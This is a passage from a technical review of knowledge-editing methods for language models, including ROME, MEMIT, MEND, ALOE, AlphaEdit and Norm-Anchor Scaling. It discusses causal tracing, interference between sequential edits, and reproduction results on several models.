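The effect can be large. For example, the keys k = (10, 0.1) and q = (0, 10) are almost perpendicular. A gradient descent step changes the output for q by about 1% as much as the output for k. With Adam's first step, the trigger is proportional to (1, 1), and the figure is 99%. Later steps and longer texts complicate this. Still, the fine-tuning in Meng and colleagues' comparison used Adam, so part of its poor specificity may come from the optimiser.

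### Editors that learn to transform gradients

The gradient for a single example shows how to make one answer more likely, but not what to leave unchanged. A learned editor is a second network trained to turn that gradient into a better edit. Such a network can easily become too large. For a weight matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, the gradient has 100 million entries, and even a linear map from it to a rank-one edit would need 2 trillion parameters.

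Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, avoided this by using the outer product. Their method, MEND, passes only the two vectors k and δ for each token through a small network, which returns two new vectors whose outer product is the edit. The network begins as the identity, so at first it returns the gradient. Training then rewards edits that make the model give the new answer on rewordings and penalises edits that change its predictions on randomly chosen inputs.

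On GPT-J, 88% of edits succeeded with MEND, compared with 80% with fine-tuning. MEND raised perplexity by 0.031, and fine-tuning raised it by 0.125. On a smaller model, the success rate was 86% using both δ and k, 80% using δ alone and 63% using k alone.

Meng and colleagues got much worse results for MEND on GPT-2 XL, where its specificity was 37.9. A version they trained on CounterFact scored 97.0 on paraphrases but only 5.5 on specificity. The likely reason is the choice of training examples. A randomly chosen input rarely has a key close to the edited one, so training did little to teach MEND to leave similar subjects unchanged.

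The edit a trained MEND network produces also depends on the model's stored coordinates, because the network applies ReLU to each entry of its hidden vectors. Rotating the model's residual stream would change the edit. *PropMEND* (2025) starts from the same rank-one gradient and trains an editor to make new facts carry over to related questions.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HiEdit*, let the editor choose the layers too. One network reads the pair of vectors from each candidate layer and selects half of the layers, and a second network writes the edits for those. The reward for the first network is how much better the result is than editing every layer. After 8,000 edits in a row to Llama-3-8B, on a question-answering dataset called zsRE, the choice of layers made little difference to whether edits succeeded but a large one to specificity:

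| Layers edited | Efficacy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by HiEdit | 82.1 | 48.4 |
| Random, at editing time only | 81.0 | 30.3 |
| Random, in training and editing | 80.1 | 33.6 |

ROME, which Meng and colleagues designed for single edits, had an efficacy of 3.3 in this test, and MEND's was zero.

HiEdit's specificity, measured here as accuracy on unrelated questions, was higher than the unedited model's 38.6. This improvement may have come simply from thousands of edits in the same question-and-answer form, which could have taught the model the format. On CounterFact, with a stricter measure that requires the right answer to be the top prediction, HiEdit's specificity was 10.8, about half the unedited model's 21.7.

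The selected layers vary somewhat with subject matter. HiEdit chose layer 13 for more than 88% of facts, but favoured layers 20 and 24 for music and layers 14 and 15 for diseases, though the music and disease findings come from 32 examples.

### Learning where an edit should apply

ROME and MEND both produce linear edits, so an edit leaks onto other keys in proportion to how far they resemble its trigger. Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, separate the vector an edit writes from its address, the set of hidden states that should receive it, and train the address directly. Their layer computes

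F(h) = Wh + U g(h)

Here h is the input to the output matrix, each column of U is the vector that one edit writes, and g(h) contains one gate per edit. Each gate compares the direction of h with a learned address vector. The gate is exactly zero when their similarity is below a threshold, so the edit has no effect, and it rises smoothly towards one as the similarity increases above the threshold. Unlike a change from W to W + D, each edit in effect adds a new hidden unit with its own nonlinearity, so storage and computation grow with the number of edits.

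The training examples cover the cases that ROME handles poorly. For each edit, they include rewordings that should open the gate, unrelated prompts that shouldn't, and prompts with a different question about the same subject. The address comes from the whole request, so it can reflect both the subject and the question. When Li and colleagues left the subject out of the key, 632 edits mapped to only 179 addresses.

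They then adjust the addresses using states the model passes through while generating text, and set each threshold from the hardest examples. They fit all the written vectors together so that each accounts for any overlap between gates.

Li and colleagues tested ALOE on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three datasets, with 839 to 1,301 edits in one model. They required exact matches, which is much stricter than checking whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, efficacy was between 95.5% and 99.9%, and specificity was between 98.1% and 100%. Every other method failed seriously in at least one combination. On Qwen3-8B, for instance, 97.9% of ROME's CounterFact edits succeeded, but its specificity never rose above 20% on that model.

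ALOE's weakness is reworded prompts, on which it gave the new answer only 22% to 47% of the time. AlphaEdit, a method designed for long series of edits, reached 81% on rewordings in CounterFact with Llama-3.1-8B, but its specificity was 33%. Neither result is satisfactory if changing the fact matters more than changing the response to particular sentences.

Most of ALOE's failures on rewordings occur because the gates stay shut. On 256 CounterFact edits, the average gate value was 0.86 for the original request and 0.057 for rewordings. This is surprising because, in an earlier test on new subjects, the address score ranked the right edit above 16 others about the same subject 86% of the time, compared with 31% for raw activations. Some of that accuracy seems to be lost between the learned score and the final gates.

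The thresholds may be one cause of the failures. Setting them from the hardest examples added 96.5 points to specificity and 24.8 to efficacy but slightly reduced success on rewordings. Li and colleagues argue that a threshold can only block unwanted activation and can't make an address cover wordings it doesn't already cover. Other failures occur after a gate has opened, when the vector the edit writes doesn't produce the right answer.

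ALOE also depends on the neuron basis, whereas ROME does not. ALOE divides h by its Euclidean length before comparing it with an address. In a gated MLP, rescaling neurons can change both the length and the direction of h without changing what the unedited model computes.

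## Whether locating a fact shows where to edit it

Meng and colleagues chose layer 18 of GPT-2 XL for ROME because causal tracing pointed to the middle layers. The argument is that restoring what the middle MLP layers compute brings back a lost answer, so those layers store the fact, so an editor should change it there. Later experiments give good reason to doubt the last step. They also weaken the reverse argument, that a successful edit shows where a fact is stored.

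### How causal tracing works

GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To find the states responsible, Meng and colleagues run the model three times.

1. **Clean run.** They record every internal state.
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which lowers the probability of "Seattle".
3. **Restored run.** They repeat the corrupted run but overwrite the state at one token and one layer with its value from the clean run.

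The indirect effect of that state is the probability it recovers:

indirect effect = P_restored(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, but that is where the model is about to answer.

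Meng and colleagues then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. Such tests usually restore five or ten adjacent layers together because one block adds too little to measure well. In a further test, they restored an early state but froze the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. The early states then lost their effect, but freezing the attention outputs instead did not cause a similar loss.

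This is good evidence that MLP computation at the subject matters for recalling facts, but weaker evidence about where the model stores a fact. A restored state contains everything the model has computed about the subject so far, including which subject it is. If restoring it brings back "Seattle", the state may already contain the city, or a later layer may still have to retrieve it. The freezing test narrows the storage location only to a range of layers.

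### Testing the inference fact by fact

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing only in averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared them one fact at a time. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and measured each layer's tracing effect as a share of the probability lost to the noise. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers, and scored each edit by how far it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

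Tracing located many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range normally edited by ROME and by MEMIT, a related method that spreads its change over several layers. Yet ROME's average score at layer 6 was 99%. At that layer, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. These figures are somewhat weaker evidence against tracing than they appear, because ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last. Much of the variance explained by layer is probably the gap between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to predict.

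But the result doesn't depend on ROME's near-perfect scores. Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and changed the task itself in case tracing suited some other kind of edit. In their example, the prompt says that the Autonomous University of Madrid is located in a certain country:

| Editing task | What the edit should do |
|---|---|
| Error injection (the usual task) | Make "Sweden" more probable |
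| Tracing reversal | Make the answer from the corrupted run more probable |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" even more probable |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more probable when noise corrupts the subject |

Across these tasks and methods, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left 41.5% unexplained. Adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more.

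The one partial success was fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points, compared with 1.5 in the other experiments. Fact forcing copies the set-up of causal tracing, including the noise, and has little practical use. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the traces to choose one. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for scores based on paraphrases and similar subjects.

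### Why a good place to edit need not hold the fact

Tracing measures where information about the answer passes through the model, but editing requires a place from which a new signal can change the answer. The two places can differ.

Suppose layers 5 to 10 each add one unit to the score of "Seattle" relative to "Paris", and no other layer contributes. Removing any one of the six leaves a lead of five, so the model still answers "Seattle". Tracing would correctly identify layers 5 to 10 as the source of that answer, but an edit to layer 12, which contributed nothing to it, would still change the answer to "Paris" by adding seven units to the score of "Paris".

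Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit works in almost any layer because many layers could store a fact, and some happen to. But they also find this surprising, since later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones.

If edits mostly override the original signal, the best layer should depend more on the model than on the fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) found roughly this in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*. They used a corrected version of ROME to edit each fact at every layer, then compared the best layer for each fact with the best fixed layer for the whole dataset. On CounterFact, the fixed layer succeeded 98.7% of the time in GPT-2 XL and at least 99.9% of the time in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Choosing the best layer for each fact after seeing the results gave 100% in all three. The gaps were largest on WikiBio, where GPT-2 XL, for example, scored 82.6% with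 the fixed layer and 89.0% with the best layer for each fact. Good layers overlapped across datasets but were at different depths in different models.

A trace can also peak at a different layer when the prompt changes but the fact doesn't. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with one prompt, layer 12 with a second and layer 20 with a third. Rewording a prompt about the Space Needle moved the peak from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a few examples, but they show why one trace is a poor basis for choosing which layer to edit.

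### From a successful edit back to a location

Researchers also often argue in the other direction, editing a location that seems responsible for a behaviour and treating success as evidence that the behaviour is located there. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) constructed a case where this evidence looks excellent but is misleading.

One study examined truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An existing method trains a simple classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, keeps the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers, and adds a fixed vector to the output of each. This made the model's answers more truthful. Doing the same with 16 randomly chosen heads often had no noticeable effect, across 16 separate random selections.

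Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vectors with the best edits they could train. If o contains the outputs of all heads in a layer and W is the matrix that writes them to the residual stream, their edit is

W → W + (Wb)aᵀ, which adds (a·o)Wb to the stream

They trained a and b on pairs of true and false answers, and allowed b to be nonzero only at the chosen heads. Edits at the 16 selected heads were now about as effective as training without that restriction, but edits at the same random heads that had seemed useless before often were too. They also tried 24 single heads, chosen at random. Five of them worked as well as the unrestricted edit, though none of the five had an accurate classifier.

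The selected heads had looked special partly because the method used the same activations to choose both which heads to edit and which vectors to add. When a head's activations barely separate true answers from false ones, the method produces a noisy vector, so a poor result from that edit is little evidence of what a better edit to the same head could do.

The strength of a single-head edit can depend on every head in the layer because, as Wang and Veitch describe the method, it restricts b but not a. Truthfulness is also a general tendency that many parts of a model could plausibly influence, so the result may be weaker for individual facts. The result still refutes the general rule. A successful edit supports a claim about location only if equally well-designed edits elsewhere fail.

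### What happens to the old fact

If an edit can win by outweighing the original signal, the old answer should survive somewhere in the edited model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for it by setting some entries of the edited matrix to zero. They trained one shared mask, which fixes the entries to remove, on thousands of different edits, so that the model would again prefer the original answers. They then applied the mask to edits of other facts:

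| Editing method and model | Entries zeroed in the masked layer | Unseen edits reversed |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% |
| ROME, Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 79% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 68% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 70% |

An edit counts as "reversed" if the old answer became more probable than the new one, even if it wasn't the top prediction. But in 60% to 78% of cases, the top prediction also matched the unedited model's. A mask trained on other facts is very unlikely to contain the answers to the edited ones, so the edits must have left the old answers recoverable. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the retrieval of facts rather than overwriting them.

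That conclusion fits the whole model better than it fits the edited layer. By construction, ROME's edited matrix returns the new value for the subject's key instead of the old one. The old answer presumably comes largely from other layers, whose weights ROME does not change.

Their explanation of the mechanism is less well supported. They found that attention blocks after the edited layer add much more to the score of an edited answer than to the score of an original one, while the contributions of later MLPs change less. The mask removes this excess. They call it "overattention", but they measured the attention blocks' output, not how much weight the blocks give the subject's token. If the edit puts a larger vector at that token, the blocks will copy a larger signal even if their attention weights stay the same.

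Holmov and colleagues also ran ROME with the mask already in place, and its success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They take this as proof that edits need the masked weights. But more than a third of edits still succeeded, and disabling any tenth of the layer's weights might hinder ROME. The mask also mostly removes weights that the edits barely changed, since the average change at masked positions was about a tenth of the average over the whole matrix. So the mask seems to block an edit's effect more than it undoes the edit.

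Changing the prompt can also bring old answers back. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes a prompting method, MEMENTO, that recovers pre-edit behaviour from models edited with MEMIT. The method also raises accuracy in unedited models, from 35.8% to 55.1%, so part of the recovery may come from a general improvement in recall.

### Attention and MLP blocks after an edit

Causal tracing examines the model before an edit. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, examined it afterwards. For each block, they calculated how much its output c changes the log-probability of an answer y when added to the stream h:

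C(y) = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

They then subtracted the same quantity in the unedited model. They did this for ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights. In both GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, attention in the middle and late layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and MLP blocks together suppressed the old one. MLP blocks hardly promoted the new answer in GPT-2 XL and promoted it modestly in Llama-2-7B.

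Cao and colleagues' result doesn't show that attention stores the edited fact, because they measured contributions at the last token of the prompt, whereas ROME writes its vector at the subject. Their measurement therefore attributes to attention what an MLP block wrote and attention carried forward. In-context editing gives a similar pattern, which suggests that much of the pattern reflects how these models normally bring information from earlier tokens to the answer.

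Cao and colleagues used the pattern to design MEGA, which changes activations while the model runs and leaves its weights alone. It learns a map from activations on prompts with the old answer to activations on prompts with the new one, and applies it when a prompt seems to concern the edited fact. Below are its success rates on 120 edits to GPT-2 XL, depending on what it changed:

| Layers changed | Attention output | Stream after attention | MLP output |
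|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 18% | 22% | 1% |
| 15–40 | 98% | 99% | 3% |
| 22–47 | 89% | 99% | 4% |
| 31–47 | 23% | 100% | 2% |

The poor results for MLP outputs are compatible with ROME's success on all 120 edits, even though ROME changes only an MLP matrix. MEGA learns its map from activations at the last token, while ROME acts at the subject, and the right kind of block to edit depends on the token. In the second column, three different ranges of layers give almost perfect success, which again shows that several sites can be sufficient.

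### What defenders of locate-then-edit can reply

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well, and never claimed that each fact has its own layer. If so, the best layer to edit shouldn't vary with the fact, and we should expect the near-zero correlations. The conjecture is consistent with ROME's use of one fixed layer, but not with the idea that a fact's own trace shows where to edit it. It also doesn't explain why ROME works at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J, which are well outside the middle.

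The case for using a fact's location to guide edits is stronger for tokens. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to reveal the role of MLP layers at the subject's last token, and that ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* extends this to two models that fill in masked words in any order and can use the whole prompt at once. In both, MEMIT edits worked best at the subject's last token and much worse at tokens after the subject.

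The same experiments give mixed results on whether locating a fact shows which layers to edit. Three ways of locating facts (causal tracing, gradients and switching off MLP blocks) agreed closely in both models, LLaDA and Dream. In LLaDA, the layers with strong tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where tracing effects had faded. These correlations compare averages over many facts, so the LLaDA result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues.

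Other recent work suggests that tracing can be useful when a model has several plausible places to edit. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), layers and words with larger tracing effects gave better and more specific edits. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that tracing effects in GPT-J peaked at layers 2–4 for formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule and at layers 13–15 for worked instances of the same rule, so its method edits the two ranges separately.

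However, the gain over a simple default can be small. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing layers in Gemma 3. Layers picked by tracing gave 95.2% success and the last three layers gave 94.8%, although tracing did better on a harder test of generalisation, 75.0 to 70.9. Datta and colleagues found that tracing beats choosing a layer at random, but that a gradient-based score that takes less compute usually beats tracing.

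The MLP site found in GPT models may not be universal. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) report in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* that attention in the earliest layers of Qwen-based models contributes more to recall than MLP blocks do. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also reports an early attention effect in Qwen2.5-7B but describes it as secondary to the MLP effect.

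### A layer is coarser than any basis inside it

Even a perfectly reliable causal trace would leave most of the editing problem unsolved, because it wouldn't show which weights to change within a layer. The MLP output matrix of one GPT-2 XL layer alone has about 10 million entries. Causal tracing restores whole vectors and uses noise with the same spread in every direction, so it passes the coordinate-change test. Rotating the residual stream or reordering the neurons doesn't move an effect from one layer to another. For the same reason, tracing cannot distinguish a fact that depends on four neurons from one that depends on a single direction or on all 6,400 neurons.

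Finer claims about location do depend on coordinates. Holmov and colleagues' mask removes individual matrix entries, and the removed entries cluster in a few residual coordinates. In GPT-2 XL, it removes 74.6% of the weights that write to coordinate 214. In a rotated copy of the model, that coordinate would be a different direction, and the same mask would generally not work. Many edits may write along a shared direction, which the mask can only approximate entry by entry. The edits also don't seem to depend on just a few neurons. When Holmov and colleagues pruned whole rows or columns instead of single entries, they had to remove 90% to 100% of the matrix to reverse nine in ten edits.

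Datta and colleagues score each layer by the inner product of two gradients, one for the old answer and one for the new. This score has a weakness similar to that of the gradient rankings Kim tested, because a rescaling that leaves the model's function intact could change which layer scores highest.

Causal tracing can produce a shortlist of tokens and layers to edit. It measures whether the model recovers one answer, but doesn't show what else depends on the same layer. Choosing from the shortlist therefore requires trying edits at each location on a sample of facts and scoring both success and specificity.

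## Many edits at once and the overlap between stored facts

A model that is a year out of date needs thousands of corrections, and ROME computes them one at a time. Batch editing computes many corrections together, while sequential editing adds them one after another to the same weights. Many experiments combine the two, for example by applying 20 batches of 100 edits in sequence. In all these cases the edits change the same few matrices, so each edit can disturb the others as well as the facts that should stay fixed.

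### MEMIT's least-squares update

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends ROME to batches. Let the columns of K be the keys of the facts to edit, and let the columns of R be the corrections that the layer's outputs need. ROME insists that the edited matrix return each new value exactly. MEMIT relaxes this to a least-squares goal, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* points out, and minimises

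|DK − R|² + λ E|Dq|²

The first term measures how far the layer falls short of the new values, and the second measures the disturbance to ordinary keys q. Setting the derivative to zero gives D(KKᵀ + λC) = RKᵀ, so

D = RKᵀ(KKᵀ + λC)⁻¹

For a single fact, this becomes r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (λ + kᵀC⁻¹k), which is ROME's edit with λ added to the denominator. MEMIT therefore makes a weaker version of the same edit. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists λ = 15,000 as the usual setting for GPT-J. GPT-J has 16,384 hidden units per layer, which is also the average of kᵀC⁻¹k over ordinary keys. A fact with an average key would receive about 52% of its correction from one layer.

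The rank of D can equal the number of edits, up to 4,096 in GPT-J. The update for a batch of 10,000 edits is therefore not low-rank, and its specificity depends on the term with C. Like ROME, MEMIT passes the coordinate-change test for the hidden layer because K and C change together.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. As *Knowledge Editing with Subspace-Aware Key-Value Mappings* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) describes, MEMIT searches for one vector δ that produces the new answer when added to the residual stream at the last of these layers, then changes each layer's weights so that the layer adds a share of δ. If six layers each added a sixth of δ and the shares summed to δ, the sum of squared weight changes would be about a sixth of what a single-layer edit would need.

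*Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025) criticizes this step. One problem is that the shares don't simply add up. The search fits δ at layer 8, but the blocks between layers 3 and 8 respond to the edit at layer 3 and may amplify it or cancel part of it. An editor can recompute the shortfall after changing each layer, but the last layer then has to make up for the errors of all the earlier ones.

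*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports that MEMIT handles a hundred times as many edits as earlier methods. Mixing two kinds of fact in one batch gave scores close to the average of the two kinds edited separately, so mixing them did not hurt performance. MEMIT does less well when edits are made one at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested this on GPT-J with a sample of 2,000 facts. The model forgot about a third as many earlier edits as it did with ROME, but its answers about similar subjects got steadily worse.

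### Why edits interfere

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extended ROME's formula to a long series of edits. After n edits, the layer's output for an untouched key q has changed by

s₁(q)r₁ + s₂(q)r₂ + … + sₙ(q)rₙ

Here rᵢ is the correction that edit i writes, and sᵢ(q) is the share of it that leaks onto q. Every edit needs a nonzero correction, so the only general way to avoid disturbing q is for every sᵢ(q) to be zero, which means that the keys are perpendicular in the geometry of C. The same sum applies to a fact edited earlier, but it includes only the edits made after that one, so the oldest edits are disturbed most.

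A layer with 16,384 hidden units can hold at most 16,384 mutually perpendicular keys, so some keys in any larger set must overlap. Hu and colleagues call this overlap "knowledge superposition" and conclude that it is the fundamental reason long series of edits fail.

They expect the disturbance to grow linearly, but that depends on whether the leaks reinforce each other. In GPT-2 XL, the typical leak onto ordinary text is about 1/80 the size of an edit. If the leaks are unrelated, they partly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of the number of edits. The total would then be an eighth the size of one edit after 100 edits, and would equal one edit after 6,400. If the leaks all point in the same direction, the total equals one edit after only 80. Hu and colleagues note that ROME and MEMIT ruin models after dozens or hundreds of sequential edits. Unrelated leaks of constant strength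 seem too weak to explain this, so either the leaks reinforce each other or the edits become stronger over the series.

### Measured overlaps between facts

Hu and colleagues measured the overlap by computing the leak between every pair of 128 CounterFact facts, in every layer of 11 models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-13B. No layer of any model had perpendicular keys. Most leaks were close to zero, but a few were very large. The last layers of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B support ROME's use of C, because the angles between their keys clustered around 90 degrees when measured in the geometry of C but not when measured on the raw activations.

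They also report that overlap is weaker in larger models and in earlier layers, and stronger in Llama-2 than in GPT-2 or Pythia. Their measure is kurtosis, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are far from it. Kurtosis is a poor guide to how much edits interfere, because it stays the same if every leak becomes ten times larger, and a few extreme pairs can raise it. A wider layer should also leak less on average under the leakage formula, whatever the model has learned.

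The most extreme pairs came from the first layer. The leak can differ between the two directions, so the table gives a range:

| Pair of subjects | GPT-2 Small | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mayakovsky, Vladimir Bukovsky | 0.87–0.98 | 1.00 |
| Pierre Trabaud, Patrick Rambaud | 0.90–0.97 | 1.00 |
| Windows 8.1, Mac OS X 10.1 | 0.82–0.94 | 1.00 |
| Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov, Nikolay Nekrasov | 0.73–0.74 | 1.00 |

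Hu and colleagues suggest that the model treats these subjects alike because they are closely related. A simpler explanation is that the names in each pair end in the same letters, and probably in the same token. In GPT-J, the attention and MLP blocks of a layer both read the same input, so the input to the first MLP block depends only on the current token. Two subjects with the same last token then have identical keys, and the leak must be exactly 1. This would also explain why GPT-J's highest leaks drop straight from 1.00 to 0.13. Editing methods normally change later layers, where the key can reflect the whole name, so these pairs overstate the problem for real edits.

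### AlphaEdit

*AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to prevent interference by letting edits respond only to directions that ordinary keys hardly use. It works in four steps.

1. **Collect keys.** The editor runs the model on facts that should stay fixed and stores their keys as the columns of K₀.
2. **Find the directions they use.** The eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ are perpendicular directions in the hidden layer, and each eigenvalue is the total squared component of the keys along that direction.
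3. **Keep the nearly unused directions.** If U₀ contains the eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero, the matrix P = U₀U₀ᵀ projects any vector into the space they span.
4. **Solve for the edit** within that space.

The result is

D = RKᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + KKᵀP + λI)⁻¹

where K_p contains the keys of earlier edits. For the first edit in a series, this simplifies to r(Pk)ᵀ / (kᵀPk + λ), so the trigger is the part of the key that lies in nearly unused directions. ROME is a softer version of the same idea. It divides each component of the key by how much ordinary keys use that direction, whereas AlphaEdit multiplies each component by either zero or one.

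If the sampled keys had no component in the allowed directions, D would return exactly zero for each of them, however large the edit. But when the sample has more keys than the layer has hidden units, usually no eigenvalue is exactly zero, so the editor has to choose a cut-off. If the mean squared component of ordinary keys is at most τ in every allowed direction, the expected disturbance is at most τ|r|² / (kᵀPk). The protection covers only text like the sample, and it is weak if the cut-off is high or if little of the subject's key lies in the allowed directions.

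In the earlier example with two hidden units, C = diag(4, 1) and k = (1, 1). With a cut-off of 2 and a negligible λ, AlphaEdit can use only the second unit, so the first row of D is (0, 1) and the expected disturbance is 1. ROME's expected disturbance was 0.8, the minimum for any edit that returns the new value exactly. AlphaEdit's advantage in long series must therefore come from something else, perhaps the K_p term, which protects earlier edits and is absent from MEMIT's formula. Comparing the complete AlphaEdit and MEMIT methods can't separate the effect of this term from that of the projection.

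AlphaEdit passes the coordinate-change test for rotations of the hidden layer but fails it for rescaling. Under a rotation Q, the keys become QK₀, P becomes QPQᵀ and D becomes DQᵀ, so the edit has the same effect as before. In the example, tripling the second unit's activations and dividing its output column by three leaves the model's function unchanged but makes C = diag(4, 9). Both directions then exceed the cut-off, so AlphaEdit can't edit at all. Halving the first unit's activations and doubling its output column instead gives C = diag(1, 1), and both directions become available. Whether a direction counts as unused therefore depends partly on the scale of the neurons, which is arbitrary in ReLU and gated MLPs.

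### Reproducing AlphaEdit

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran the published code on the three original models and five others. These are their CounterFact results after 2,000 edits in batches of 100, where the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one:

| Model | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | Specificity before | Specificity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
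| Llama-3-8B | 99.3 | 93.4 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 94.6 | 78.1 | 66.1 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 96.1 | 83.4 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8 | 88.8 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5 | 90.9 | 87.1 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.7 | 87.0 | 85.1 | 60.0 |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 48.9 | 50.0 | 54.5 | 49.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 45.3 | 48.2 | 86.1 | 55.2 |

The first three rows match the original paper's results to within about one point. Specificity fell by 8 to 21 points even in these models, where the method works as intended, so the guarantee has limits.

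Suresh and Hariharan suspect that AlphaEdit failed on Phi-3 because that model combines several weight matrices into one. But the unedited Phi-3 already preferred the false answer 46% of the time and gave "Paris" and "Berlin" about the same probability. Something was wrong before the edit, so this result is weak evidence about AlphaEdit. For Gemma-2, they blame a normalisation step after the MLP block, which rescales whatever the edit adds. This could explain why the new answers failed to appear. It couldn't break the protection, because if D returns zero for a preserved key, the normalisation step receives the same input as before the edit.

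Suresh and Hariharan then continued to 10,000 edits on four models. At 5,000, efficacy was between 48 and 49 in all four. Efficacy and specificity each compare two answers, so a model that ignores the subject should score about 50 on both, and the edits had in effect stopped working. At 10,000 edits, efficacy was still about 48 in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-3B, but it was 69 in Llama-3-8B and 98 in GPT-J. Another 5,000 edits shouldn't repair a damaged model, so GPT-J's low score at 5,000 may be a measurement error, though the paper doesn't settle this.

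Llama-3-8B started with the best scores, and its general abilities declined most. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, its score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones, was stable for about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply.

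The edited models also wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan found a likely fault in the code that generates text, and replacing that code improved the writing of the unedited models but not the edited ones. However, Park and colleagues measured almost the same fluency in Llama-3-8B after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits as before (633.6, compared with 634.9). The incoherence may come from the larger number of edits or from a remaining fault in the code.

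### Growing weights

In *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why models collapse suddenly. They analyse ROME's update with C replaced by the identity. Such an edit replaces the part of W that acts along k and leaves the part that acts on perpendicular inputs alone. The squared size of the matrix therefore changes by a simple amount:

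|Wₙ|² = |Wₙ₋₁|² + (|v_new|² − |v_old|²) / |k|²

The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that the search for v returns longer values as the weights grow, which makes the weights grow further, so the growth is exponential. In Llama-3 and GPT-J, the logarithm of the matrix's size rose roughly linearly with the number of edits, and editing scores fell as it rose.

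The corrections rᵢ grow along with the values and make every leak larger. This is a more likely source of harm than large weights themselves, since rescaling the neurons of a gated MLP can make W larger without changing the model's function. Growing leaks would explain why models collapse much sooner than expected from leaks of constant strength.

Their remedy, Norm-Anchor Scaling (NAS), rescales each new value to a fixed length, which they estimate from 1,000 trial edits on the unedited model. They count a model as collapsed when the harmonic mean of efficacy, paraphrase score and specificity falls below 60. On Llama-3-8B, with edits made one at a time, NAS delayed MEMIT's collapse from 400 edits to 1,500. AlphaEdit collapsed at 4,000 edits without NAS, but didn't collapse in a series of 20,877 edits with it.

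NAS changes only the length of what each edit writes, so this is good evidence that length matters. But length can't be the whole explanation, because MEMIT still collapsed at 1,500 edits with the lengths fixed.

### Restricting what an edit reads and writes

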